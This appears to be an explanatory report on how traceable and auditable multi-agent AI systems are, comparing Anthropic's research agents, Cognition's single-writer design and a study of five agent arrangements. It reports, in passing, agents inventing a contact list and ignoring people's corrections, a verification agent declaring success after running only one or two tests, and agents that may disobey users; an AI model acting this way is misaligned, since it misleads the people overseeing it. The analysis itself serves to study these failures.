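# Interpretability and auditability of multi-agent AI systems, and whether simpler architectures keep their benefits

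## Teams of AI agents and what an audit of them asks

A multi-agent AI system is two or more AI agents that exchange messages or share a workspace to do a task. An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that works in a loop, choosing actions such as a web search and reading the results. Developers split work among several agents mostly because a large task can exceed what one agent can handle. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that as a task grows, the different skills it needs begin to conflict inside a single agent's instructions and limited memory.

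Splitting work among agents makes the result harder to explain later, because a team leaves several records linked by messages instead of the one continuous record a single agent leaves. An error in the final answer may have started in any agent's work or in a handoff between two agents. That raises the questions of how well people can find out what a team did and why, and how much of its advantage a simpler design would keep.

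In mid-2026, businesses still rarely connected AI agents into teams on purpose. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms and found that most had several agents but had not deliberately linked them. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent starts others to work on parts of a job in parallel.

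### One agent's loop

Anthropic describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Reid and colleagues break the loop into repeated planning, acting and observing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write it as formulas. The agent's history at step t is hₜ, which begins with the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, aₜ = π(hₜ), where π is the model's way of choosing. The environment, such as a search engine or a file system, returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). The software around the model then appends both to the history, giving hₜ₊₁ for the next round. An agent looking for code that uses the data library pandas might search for "pandas", observe "Found 5 files", and then open one of them.

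A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is called its context window, and engineers measure it in tokens, units of about a word or less. When the history no longer fits in the window, the software cuts some of it.

A trace records, in order, each agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages during a run. When there is only one agent, the trace is roughly the same as that agent's history. In a team, each agent has its own history, which includes the other agents' work only as messages or shared files.

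### Five ways to arrange agents

Kim and colleagues, a group at Google and MIT, distinguish five arrangements by who exchanges messages with whom.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | One agent does all the reasoning and acting |
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
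| Centralized | An orchestrator and each of its subagents | The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator and its subagents, plus some subagents among themselves | The orchestrator combines the results after some direct exchange between subagents |

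An orchestrator with six subagents has six channels to watch, while six peers that all message each other have fifteen. Adding agents also increases computation. If one agent needs up to k model calls, n independent agents need about n times k, and each further round of exchange between agents requires more. Coordination overhead is the extra turns, messages or tokens that a team uses compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues also measured how well the five arrangements perform, and the ranking changed with the task.

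Real products mix these designs and vary how agents communicate. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) includes the message bus, in which agents publish messages to a router that delivers them to agents subscribed to the topic. If the router drops a message, the system doesn't crash, but the work isn't done. Agents can also coordinate without messages by reading and writing shared files.

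### A report with an invented figure

A small example comes from Fiddler AI's *How to Trace Agent Handoffs in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three agents at an asset management firm prepare a financial report. Agent A fetches market data, agent B analyses it, and agent C writes the report for clients. (This chain resembles the centralized arrangement, with ordinary software in the orchestrator's place and the order of work fixed in advance.)

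One morning B's output comes to 14,000 tokens, but C receives only 8,000 of them, a partial summary that lacks a table of verified figures. C then supplies a quarterly earnings figure that appears nowhere in the source data. All three agents finish normally, and the logs show no errors, timeouts or safety rule breaches. Fiddler AI sells monitoring software and does not name the firm, so the story shows how such a failure can happen, but is not evidence of how often it does.

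Two studies give better evidence that quiet failures are common. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test suite around 12 example multi-agent systems and classified the failures in their experiments. In about 75% of the failures, the system returned plausible output that was incomplete or factually wrong, with no error signal. Crashes and timeouts made up about 8%. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use. People looking at its output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing through most incidents. None of these figures comes from a comparison with single agents on the same tasks, so they don't show that teams fail more quietly than single agents do.

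### Four questions about the figure

Tracing establishes what happened. For the financial report, this means finding that B sent 14,000 tokens, C received 8,000, and the missing part contained the table. The firm's logs recorded three successes and no sign of the loss. Logging more events does not always help. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the event.

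The question of why the error happened belongs to interpretability, which is how far people can understand a system's behaviour from its internal states or its record. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, and calls the reasons a system gives its users "explainability". A perfect trace of the handover explains why C lacked the table, but not why C wrote a number when it could have reported a gap. If an engineer ran C again with the table restored and got a correct figure, that would support the view that the cut caused the error. Asking C for its reasons gives weaker evidence because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the strategy it acts on.

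Another question is who or what was responsible for the failure. Agent B produced more text than the next agent could take, a piece of software cut it without warning, and agent C made up a number. Whoever set the limit also played a part. Researchers usually study a narrower task, failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Benchmarks differ in how they define this "decisive step". According to Reid and colleagues, attribution can fail because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to find even in a complete record, or because no decisive step exists and the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable. The made-up number does not quite fit the last case, since making up a number is wrong whatever came before. But fixing only agent C would leave the software cutting text without warning.

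Auditability is how far someone other than the builder can establish and check all this. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent records, distinguishes knowing what happened from proving it to third parties.

Nian and colleagues split an auditor's verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. If the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell whether the system followed the rule. For example, if the firm requires every figure in a client report to come from a verified table, an auditor can't check compliance using a log that omits what C received, however many other events it records.

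Logs vary in how well they protect evidence from tampering. Anyone with access to an ordinary log can change it without leaving a trace. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change breaks the chain. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the operator's system.

A system can do well on one question and badly on another. If the firm kept every message in full in a database that its own staff could edit, its engineers could quickly trace the invented figure, but a client's auditor would have little reason to believe them. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a real program with a different gap. It intercepts each tool call before the call runs, records the arguments and output, and signs the entry so that an outsider can check that nobody has altered it. The entry identifies the agent that made the call, but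 not the full chain of agents that passed the task down to it, so part of the call's provenance (which agents, tools and data produced it, and in what order) is missing.

### Harder to examine, or easier

A team of agents produces more text than a single agent, usually using 3 to 10 times as many tokens on equivalent tasks, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026). Reid and colleagues warn that human reviewers tire when they have this much to read and start to approve by reflex. However, some of the extra tokens are the same context copied to several agents, and a reader can skip those.

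Messages also lose information. Kim and colleagues note that a single agent has its whole history available, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes on a request for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Everything in the message was accurate, so an investigator has to notice what it left out. A single agent can also lose information when software cuts its history to fit the context window, but a team risks losing it at every handover.

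Some behaviour arises only when agents interact. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. According to Reid and colleagues, a Claude model then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

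Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for such patterns in 3,211 failed debates between agents. They found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9%, but this figure is high almost by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct itself. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but a wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Testing each agent alone would miss that difference. The debates used open-weight models, several of them small, and stronger models may behave differently.

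Other developers expect division into roles to make work easier to inspect. They can add a check wherever one agent hands work to another. If the chatbot in the travel example has to fill in a form, an empty field for the departure airport stops the booking. A required field for the verified table could have stopped the financial report in the same way. A single agent has no such handover in the middle of its work. A separate agent can also review work without the context of the agent that produced it. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, a reviewing agent that starts without the coding agent's context finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no figure for false alarms.

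Both views are hypotheses. A direct test would give a team and a single agent the same task with the same planted error, and measure how quickly and accurately outsiders find it. Studies usually measure either performance or ease of diagnosis, and rarely both on the same runs.

### What "simpler" can mean

In the plainest sense, a simpler architecture has fewer agents. Anthropic says it has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams, then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. Testing whether that holds in general requires a fair comparison. A team that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent might do better for that reason alone, so researchers prefer budget-matched comparisons, in which both systems are allowed the same amount of a stated resource.

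A design can also keep many agents but reduce their communication. The extreme case is majority voting over samples, also called self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer becomes the output.

Yan favours a third kind of simplicity, in which several agents may read, advise and review but only one may change things. Such a system can be large, and its agents can exchange many messages, but it is simple in that the same agent makes every change.

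These choices would have affected the financial report differently. A single agent would have needed no handover, but it would have had to fit the market data, the analysis and the report in one context window. Less communication would have made matters worse, because the figure went wrong when the agents passed on too little text. The firm already had a single writer, since only C wrote the report. An investigator can therefore see where the wrong figure entered, but having one writer didn't keep it out.

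## Two deployed designs: Anthropic's research agents and Cognition's single writer

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. Writing for Cognition, Yan argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that developers should normally use a single agent. Anthropic then described the team of agents behind Claude's Research feature in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Both companies were writing about products they sell, and nearly all the figures below are their own.

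### From a question to a cited report

Research answers questions by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected services. It uses the centralized arrangement, with a lead agent as orchestrator. A run goes like this:

1. The lead agent reads the question, works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. If the window's contents exceed 200,000 tokens, the software cuts them, and the plan has to survive the cut.
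2. The lead creates subagents, usually three to five at once. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context window, judges what comes back, and adjusts its next query. It then condenses its findings and returns them to the lead.
4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it creates more subagents or changes its plan.
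5. When the research is finished, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where the sources support each claim. The user gets the report with its citations.

The written assignments in step 2 were a response to early failures. At first the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the lead's instructions for matching effort to the complexity of the task. A simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents, and complex research may need more than ten.

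The lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish before it continues. Meanwhile, it can't redirect them, they can't coordinate with one another, and one slow search can hold up the entire system. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because waiting keeps coordination simple. It probably also makes the record easier to read, since every finding reaches the lead at a known point. Anthropic expected to eventually let agents work without waiting for each other, and warned that this would make it harder to keep their information consistent and to handle errors that spread between them.

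### What the 90.2% gain measures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, such as from 40 to about 76, but Anthropic does not give the two scores or the number of questions. Its one example is a task to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting the job among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

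Anthropic mostly credits the extra tokens for the gain. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. These are correlations, and they come from a different test than the 90.2% gain, so they do not show that tokens produced 80% of that gain.

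In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. This ratio is rough, because people may give multi-agent systems larger jobs, but it falls within Anthropic's later estimate of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks.

The 90.2% figure therefore probably comes from comparing a team with a single agent that did far less work. The two systems also differed in how many context windows they had and which models they ran, though the difference in models, if anything, hurt the team, because Sonnet 4 was the smaller model. A single agent with 3.75 times its usual tokens might have closed most of the gap or hardly any of it. We can't tell from this test, because it did not hold the token budget fixed.

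Anthropic argues that teams work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem". One agent with a 200,000-token window can't hold four times as much material, and it loses earlier findings if it keeps searching. On this view, the architecture makes the extra spending useful. This is plausible for the board-member task, which consists of many separate lookups. But a single agent can also save notes to a file and continue, and a developer can run several independent agents without an orchestrator. Only a budget-matched comparison would show how much the orchestrator adds.

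Using a better model is another alternative to adding more agents. Anthropic found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Failures the builders could not explain

Users complained that Research was "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers could not see why. The agents might have written bad search queries, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool. Rerunning the program, the usual way to reproduce a software fault, may not reveal the cause, because the agents make different choices even when the prompt is identical. One run may consult three sources and the next ten, and both may be valid. A second run may therefore succeed without showing why the first failed.

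The engineers solved this by adding full tracing to the live product, which let them diagnose and fix failures systematically. Anthropic doesn't report how many failures there were or how much time tracing saved. Even the people who built the system could not explain its failures without a record of the run, so an outsider would be unlikely to manage it.

Some of the difficulty came from the team structure. Small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour in ways the developers did not predict, probably because the lead writes new assignments in every run, so a change to its instructions reaches the subagents through text that no developer has reviewed. An engineer who finds a subagent searching for the wrong thing has to check the assignment it received, and then why the lead wrote it. Anthropic also moves users to a new version gradually while keeping the old one running,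 so a trace is much less useful if it doesn't record the version.

Because there is no single correct path to an answer, Anthropic mainly grades results. A language model scores each report for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Human testers still caught problems that the automated grading missed. For example, early agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank high in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the agents' prompts.

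Anthropic also monitors how agents make decisions and interact, but to protect users' privacy it does not monitor the contents of individual conversations. This monitoring could reveal that a lead had started twelve subagents for a simple question, or that one subagent kept repeating a search. Finding out that a subagent had misread a web page, or that the lead had turned a tentative finding into a firm one, would require reading the conversation. The monitoring would also have missed the invented earnings figure in the asset manager's report, since all three agents finished normally. Anthropic does not explain whether its engineers may read a conversation when its user reports a problem.

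Citations fill part of this gap for the user, who can open a source and check a claim without seeing any trace. However, the citation agent matches claims to sources after the research is over, so a citation shows where a claim has support but not which subagent found the claim or what that subagent left out when it condensed its findings.

People with access to all the text might not read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. In response, employees have built tools that help them see what their agents are doing.

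### The case for one writer

Cognition objects to teams of agents because each agent lacks information it needs. Yan illustrated this in 2025 with a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two mismatched parts.

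Copying the user's request to both subagents would only partly help. In a real product, the request has usually developed over a long conversation, and the orchestrator has already used tools to decide how to split the work. Any detail from that history can affect what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share context, and to share agents' full traces instead of individual messages.

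Two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's work, even if both have the full history. They might both understand the game correctly and still choose different visual styles. This led Yan to another principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions produce bad results. For example, an agent that draws a bird also chooses a style, whether or not it writes that choice down.

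The simplest design that satisfies both principles is one agent that works through the task in sequence. Yan conceded that a very large task would overflow the agent's context window, and suggested using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. He called this hard to get right, and Cognition had trained a smaller model to do it. If the developer kept the full history, an investigator could still recover details lost in compression.

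Yan also gave an example from real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the edit and make it in one step. Removing the handover removed a source of error, but Yan gives no error rates, and his post contains no controlled comparison of single agents with teams.

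The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic advised against using multiple agents for work in which they must share the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding tasks. In its research system, subagents gather information and a lead agent combines the findings. In April 2026, Yan noted that both companies had reached similar conclusions about using multiple agents first for work that only involves reading.

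### Reviewers that start without context

By then Cognition was using multi-agent systems too, and Yan revised his advice. He now argued that extra agents could advise and review, as long as one agent did the writing. He still opposed having several agents write in parallel, because their choices about style and unusual cases tend to conflict.

Among Cognition's examples, only the reviewer comes with figures. It finds an average of two bugs per code change, about 58% of them severe (logic errors, missed edge cases or security holes). The two agents go back and forth until they have resolved most of the bugs, usually before a person looks at the code. Cognition gives no comparison, so the figures don't show how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own work, or how many a human reviewer would have found.

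Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand, which is in tension with the 2025 principle of sharing full traces. Yan offers two explanations. The first is that models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, and after hours of work the coding agent has a long history of instructions, commands and abandoned attempts. The reviewer starts with only the code change and looks up whatever else it needs. The second is that the reviewer hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it is free to question code that follows them. For example, it may object to insecure code that the coding agent wrote because the user asked for it.

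Because the reviewer lacks this context, some of what it flags as bugs is what the user wanted. The coding agent therefore compares the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and decides which findings to act on. Yan warns that without this filter, the agents can loop, disobey the user or do work nobody asked for.

Anthropic's experience was broadly similar. In January 2026 it advised against dividing software work into roles such as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer. In one experiment with those four roles, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. But Anthropic recommended a separate agent for verification, because checking a finished product against stated criteria requires little background. The main danger is that this agent declares success after running one or two tests and seeing them pass, so Anthropic recommends explicitly telling it to run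 the complete test suite. An auditor who finds "passed" in a log would therefore want to see which tests the agent ran.

Cognition's experience with advisers was more mixed. It let SWE-1.5, a small, fast model, consult a larger model, or "smart friend", whenever a task became difficult, but SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when it needed help and what to ask. The arrangement worked better between two strong models, such as Claude and GPT, where the aim was to send each subtask to whichever model handled it best. Cognition found it reasonable to give the adviser a copy of the main model's full context, the opposite of what worked for the reviewer.

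### What one writer does for tracing

Neither company has published a measurement of how a single writer affects tracing, but the design suggests it would make tracing easier. If one agent makes every change, an investigator can trace each line of the finished code to a step in one continuous history and see what the agent had read by then. Each of the two Flappy Bird subagents might have made a reasonable choice on its own, so an investigator would have to compare their histories to find the mismatch.

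Finding the writer's step does not always reveal where the mistake began. Suppose the reviewer reports a bug that doesn't exist, and the coding agent damages working code to fix it. The harmful edit is in the coding agent's history, but the error started with the reviewer, so the investigator also needs the reviewer's trace. The coding agent can also wrongly dismiss a correct warning. This changes no code, so only the messages between the agents would show it.

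Research has the same limit. The lead combines the subagents' findings but sees only a condensed version of their work. An investigator could learn from the lead's trace that a subagent reported a wrong number, but would need the subagent's own trace to tell whether the web page was wrong or the subagent misread it. Anthropic suggests that subagents save some results as files and send the lead a short reference, which avoids losing details in a summary. But if those files go straight into the finished product, it no longer has a single writer.

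### Changes since then

Cognition has loosened its rule in practice. In March 2026 it announced a version of Devin that splits a large task among other Devins working in parallel. Each one has its own virtual machine and tests its own changes, and the main Devin resolves conflicts and compiles the results (*Devin can now Manage Devins*, 2026). Several agents can therefore write at once, though on separate pieces. In April, Yan wrote that writing should stay with one agent, but he included this arrangement among the designs that work, so the rule seems to apply within each piece, not to the whole project.

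The arrangement brought back some of the problems he had described in 2025. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they barely knew, and they assumed that the other agents knew what they knew. Agents also did not pass discoveries on to the rest of the team unless Cognition specifically worked on getting them to. A person can check each managed Devin's work by opening its session link. The main Devin can also read the others' full histories, and Cognition says it uses these to improve how it divides the next task. Later in 2026 the company added a dashboard for managing many agents, as described in *Cognition launches Devin Desktop for managing AI coding agents across engineering workflows*.

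Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) names Research as one of the company's own systems that use subagents, but recommends that business customers use a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In comparisons across several companies, this design frequently beat subagents on quality and often cost less too. Where it did both, extra spending can't explain its advantage, though it might explain Research's. However, Anthropic does not name the companies, and a redesign that removes agents may also improve the instructions.

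Merging agents can also remove a useful check. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade-press account of the same advice, describes a customer support agent that became faster after the merger but began answering a question about delivery dates itself. Before the merger, handing the question to the shipping specialist took longer but ensured that an agent looked up the answer.

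Anthropic has also tried much larger teams with many writers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on one shared codebase. They produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that could build the Linux operating system kernel. The agents cost about $20,000 to run.

In November 2026 the company used a larger team, with one lead and 999 helpers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each agent had its own branch in the version-control system Git, where it could write without disturbing the others. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database; the 2025 subagents had no equivalent. An automated classifier checked every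 command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

The larger team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and used about three times as many output tokens. But the larger team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier work, so the difference can't be credited to its size or organization alone.

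Yan had already argued that large demonstrations of this kind, including a 100,000-line C compiler, have a simple test of success that most real software lacks. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to read the work of 1,000 agents to know that the theorem follows. A research report has no such checker, so a reader who doubts a claim has to go back to the sources or the trace.

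## One experiment on five ways of organising agents

The comparisons that Anthropic and Cognition published usually changed several things at once, but Kim and colleagues tried to change only how the agents were arranged. They gave the five arrangements introduced earlier (single agent, independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) the same tools and task prompts, and ran them with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement needed one. The experiment measured performance, and only its counts of error types are relevant to how well someone could explain a run.

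The latest version covers 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Earlier versions covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Adding two benchmarks changed several results considerably, so figures from the earlier versions shouldn't be mixed with the ones below. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in July 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

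The table shows the average share of tasks completed, across models.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
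| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |

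Using a team reduced performance by 0.3% on average across all benchmarks and arrangements. Finance Agent was the only benchmark where teams greatly improved performance, and PlanCraft was the only one where every team greatly reduced it.

### Why financial research gained and crafting lost

Finance Agent has 50 questions, each of which typically takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Centralized teams had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, which Kim and colleagues report as a relative gain of 80.8%. The traces suggest that the teams did better because they divided the work. A single agent searched for news of a merger, looked up company filings in limited depth, and then spent its third to seventh turns going through sources one at a time without covering enough of them. In a centralized team, one subagent took regulation and news, another took the filings, and a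 third assessed the effects on operations. None needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator combined the findings at the end.

In PlanCraft, an agent makes an item by following recipes with the materials it has. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The team used much of its budget on messages about these steps. Centralized teams completed 28.2% of the PlanCraft tasks, about half as many as single agents.

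Independent teams did even worse, at 17.0%. The diorite example doesn't explain this, because independent teams don't divide the work. Each member is a model that could often have finished the task alone, but it got fewer steps than a single agent, and the aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Either could have caused the drop. The experiment didn't include majority voting over samples, so this result isn't evidence against it.

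Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task splits into parts that agents can work on separately. Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score on the study's complexity scale (0.41 and 0.42 out of 1), so complexity alone doesn't explain the results. But the researchers judged how well each task splits after seeing how the teams did, and adjusted the complexity scores to fit the results. The explanation is plausible for both examples, but a developer with a new kind of task would have to guess whether it resembles the financial questions or the diorite wall.

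Some of the gain on Finance Agent may also come from extra iterations. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum total number of iterations, giving the single agent more to make up for the teams' parallel work. Yet their appendix gives the single agent a limit of 10 iterations, while the three subagents of a centralized team could use up to 45 between them (three each per round, for up to five rounds). If the single agent had to stop after 10 iterations, a higher limit might have closed part of the gap.

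### The cost of coordination

Kim and colleagues counted how many turns each arrangement took per task and defined coordination overhead as the percentage increase over a single agent:

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100

A centralized team took 27.7 turns and a single agent took 7.2, so the team's overhead is 285%. The table also includes the study's trace-level measure of error.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Trace-level error amplification |
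|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

In places the study describes the same percentages as extra messages or extra tokens, but the arithmetic works only for turns. The difference matters because Kim and colleagues say every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. That is about 670 tokens a turn over 7.2 turns, 170 over 27.7 turns, and 110 over a hybrid team's 44.3 turns. On this account, teams do worse on step-by-step tasks because they have too few tokens to reason with in each turn.

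The study's other figures cast doubt on whether the budgets were equal. Single agents had 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and centralized teams had 21.5, although their average success rates were nearly identical (46.6% and 46.3%). The centralized teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the researchers matched the tokens spent on reasoning but not the text that agents had to read, which grows with every message. A threefold difference is at the low end of Anthropic's estimate of how many more tokens teams use than single agents.

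Overhead grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to the average number of turns for n agents, which implies about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They infer that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason well. The number of turns also depends on how the agents are arranged. With three agents, independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralized teams took 26.1. Three or four agents isn't a general limit, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven when the researchers varied the team size from one to nine.

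With 285% overhead, an auditor has nearly four times as many turns to read. The figure doesn't measure how much harder the audit would be, because turns differ in length and some are repetitive. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people could find errors in the traces under time pressure, or compare how well readers did with different arrangements.

### Two measures of error

The study's best-known figures on errors are that independent agents amplify them 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed about 53% of the time, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often.

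Kim and colleagues use a separate task-level measure for wrong outcomes, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

where P is the share of tasks completed. They put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. (The average success rates in the study give about 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.) The averages hide differences between tasks. On PlanCraft, an independent team's ratio is 0.830 / 0.432, or 1.9. On Finance Agent, a centralized team's ratio is 0.369 / 0.651, or 0.57, so the team made far fewer errors than the single agent.

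Kim and colleagues describe the 17.2 and 4.4 as estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be multiples of the whole run's work, since independent teams took only 1.58 times as many turns as a single agent. Independent teams also have the highest figure, which is odd because their members do not coordinate, and Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in these teams when they classified the errors. They attribute the 17.2 to errors that pass straight into the final output because no other agent checks them.

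The task-level ratio can therefore support a claim about how often users get a wrong result. The trace-level figures can at most be used to rank arrangements by how well they contain errors during a run, with centralized teams at the top. Trace-level amplification also did little to help predict performance, as its effect was indistinguishable from zero after controlling for the other coordination measures (p = 0.66).

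The counts of error types are more useful for understanding how an orchestrator changes a run. Agents left out information established earlier in about 16% to 25% of baseline cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Centralized teams also contradicted themselves less often, at 9.1% against a baseline of 12% to 19%. More communication did not increase the benefit. Hybrid teams, whose subagents also message each other, had coordination failures such as misread messages in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams. These counts show where errors tend to occur, but not which agent caused a given error.

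### The 45% threshold

The study's most practical claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. It comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. The equation predicts performance from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and the coordination measures. Two of its terms determine the threshold. The number of agents has a small positive effect, 0.040, and an interaction term of −0.236 reduces it as the single agent's score rises. The effect of more agents is thus proportional to

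0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. This reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The intuition is simple: a weak single agent leaves room for improvement, while a strong one leaves the team mostly with the costs of coordination.

The 45% threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well below or well above 45%. The interaction term's p-value of 0.004 assumes that the 260 results are independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are related. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score stayed significant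 after the same correction. But that term is positive, which means that teams also do well where a single agent does well. This is true of any easy benchmark and isn't evidence of a ceiling.

A check on the two coding benchmarks gives more direct support. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four team arrangements would beat the single agent. The one miss was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a single agent scored 65% and a decentralized team 70%.

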